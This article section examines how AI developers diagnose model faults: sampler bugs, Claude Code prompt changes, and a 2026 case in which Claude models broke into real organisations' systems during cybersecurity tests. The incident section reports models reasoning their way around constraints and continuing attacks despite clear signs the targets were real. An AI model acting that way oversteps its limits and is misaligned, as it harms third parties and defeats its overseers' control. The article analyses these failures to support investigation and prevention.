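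InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks of individual pieces of code. Regularly comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have caught the bug, if the tests included the batch sizes at which the approximate method failed.

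Similar complaints in 2026 had other causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that made the same models seem less capable. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the record of earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the length limit for two different models, and Anthropic withdrew it. Removing one line while keeping the model fixed is a better-controlled test than rolling back a whole update.

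### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to model misconduct, because the models had often described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

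In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. The new assessment found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The investigators reached this view partly by replaying the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence. In replays from one point in the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, adding clearer signs that the target was a real system raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays whether or not those signs were added. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it. If the model had gone ahead only because it mistakenly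 believed it was in a simulation, the clearer signs should have made it more cautious.

The configuration mistake and the model's conduct therefore explain different parts of the incident. Anthropic believes none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But in a simulation of the same kind of situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves.

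Anthropic found no single cause in training. Milder cases of the model arguing its way around a constraint fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic takes the decline as a sign that its rewards didn't directly encourage such reasoning. The rewards may still have failed to discourage it enough.

The best evidence about training comes from two runs that started from the same copy of the model, saved partway through reinforcement learning. One run produced the released Mythos 5. The other included more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The shared starting copy averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the model trained with the extra tasks 2.8.

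The two runs had the same starting point, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards. The extra tasks are the likely reason, although the released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the other run had it. A wrong or incomplete target is therefore more likely than a faulty algorithm. But the extra tasks changed both the situations training covered and the behaviour it rewarded there, so the comparison can't show whether the original rewards favoured recklessness or never addressed situations like these.

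Anthropic had tried early forms of such tasks in another version of Mythos 5. It released the version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake.

### What outsiders cannot check

None of these companies has published enough for an outsider to repeat its investigation. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the July incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models differed in both their training and the tests they faced, so the incidents alone can't show which difference mattered. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o has a similar weakness because the company released several changes at once.

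The companies also have an interest in the answer, because a bug is a less damaging explanation than a secret attempt to save money. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of heavy demand, but only Anthropic has the records that could prove this. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints and didn't trust its later explanation. One of the three causes in that case was a deliberate choice to trade some quality for speed, although Anthropic had announced it inside the product.

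A company can also benefit from making its models sound dangerous. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, joked that Anthropic was competing with OpenAI over whose models had broken into more companies. Anthropic's September assessment is more credible than its July report partly because it withdrew an explanation that was more favorable to the models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff so that METR can run its own investigation.

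### Records that would allow a firmer verdict

Developers could answer more of these questions if they kept the right records before anything went wrong.

| Record | Test | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model from before and during an update | Retrain from the same copy with one change left out | Which change caused the fault? |
| Scores from each reward signal, with their weights and β | Run best-of-n sampling with the old and new rewards | Does the new reward favour the fault? |
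| Complete prompts, including system prompts and stored memories | Remove one part at a time and keep the model fixed | Did the prompt cause the fault? |
| Token probabilities, sampler settings, chip type and software version | Repeat the selection with a slow, exact sampler | Did the sampler distort the model's output? |

Sampler logs could expose a bug without including any of the user's text. For each token, the software could record the probability of the most likely choice, after applying the threshold, and whether the sampler picked it. If those probabilities average 0.8 over 100,000 tokens, a working sampler should pick the most likely token about 80,000 times, with a standard deviation of at most 126. A bug that dropped the most likely token at a random 1% of positions would lower the count by about 800, far more than chance could explain. Engineers could find the fault by running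 this check separately for each chip type, software version and batch size.
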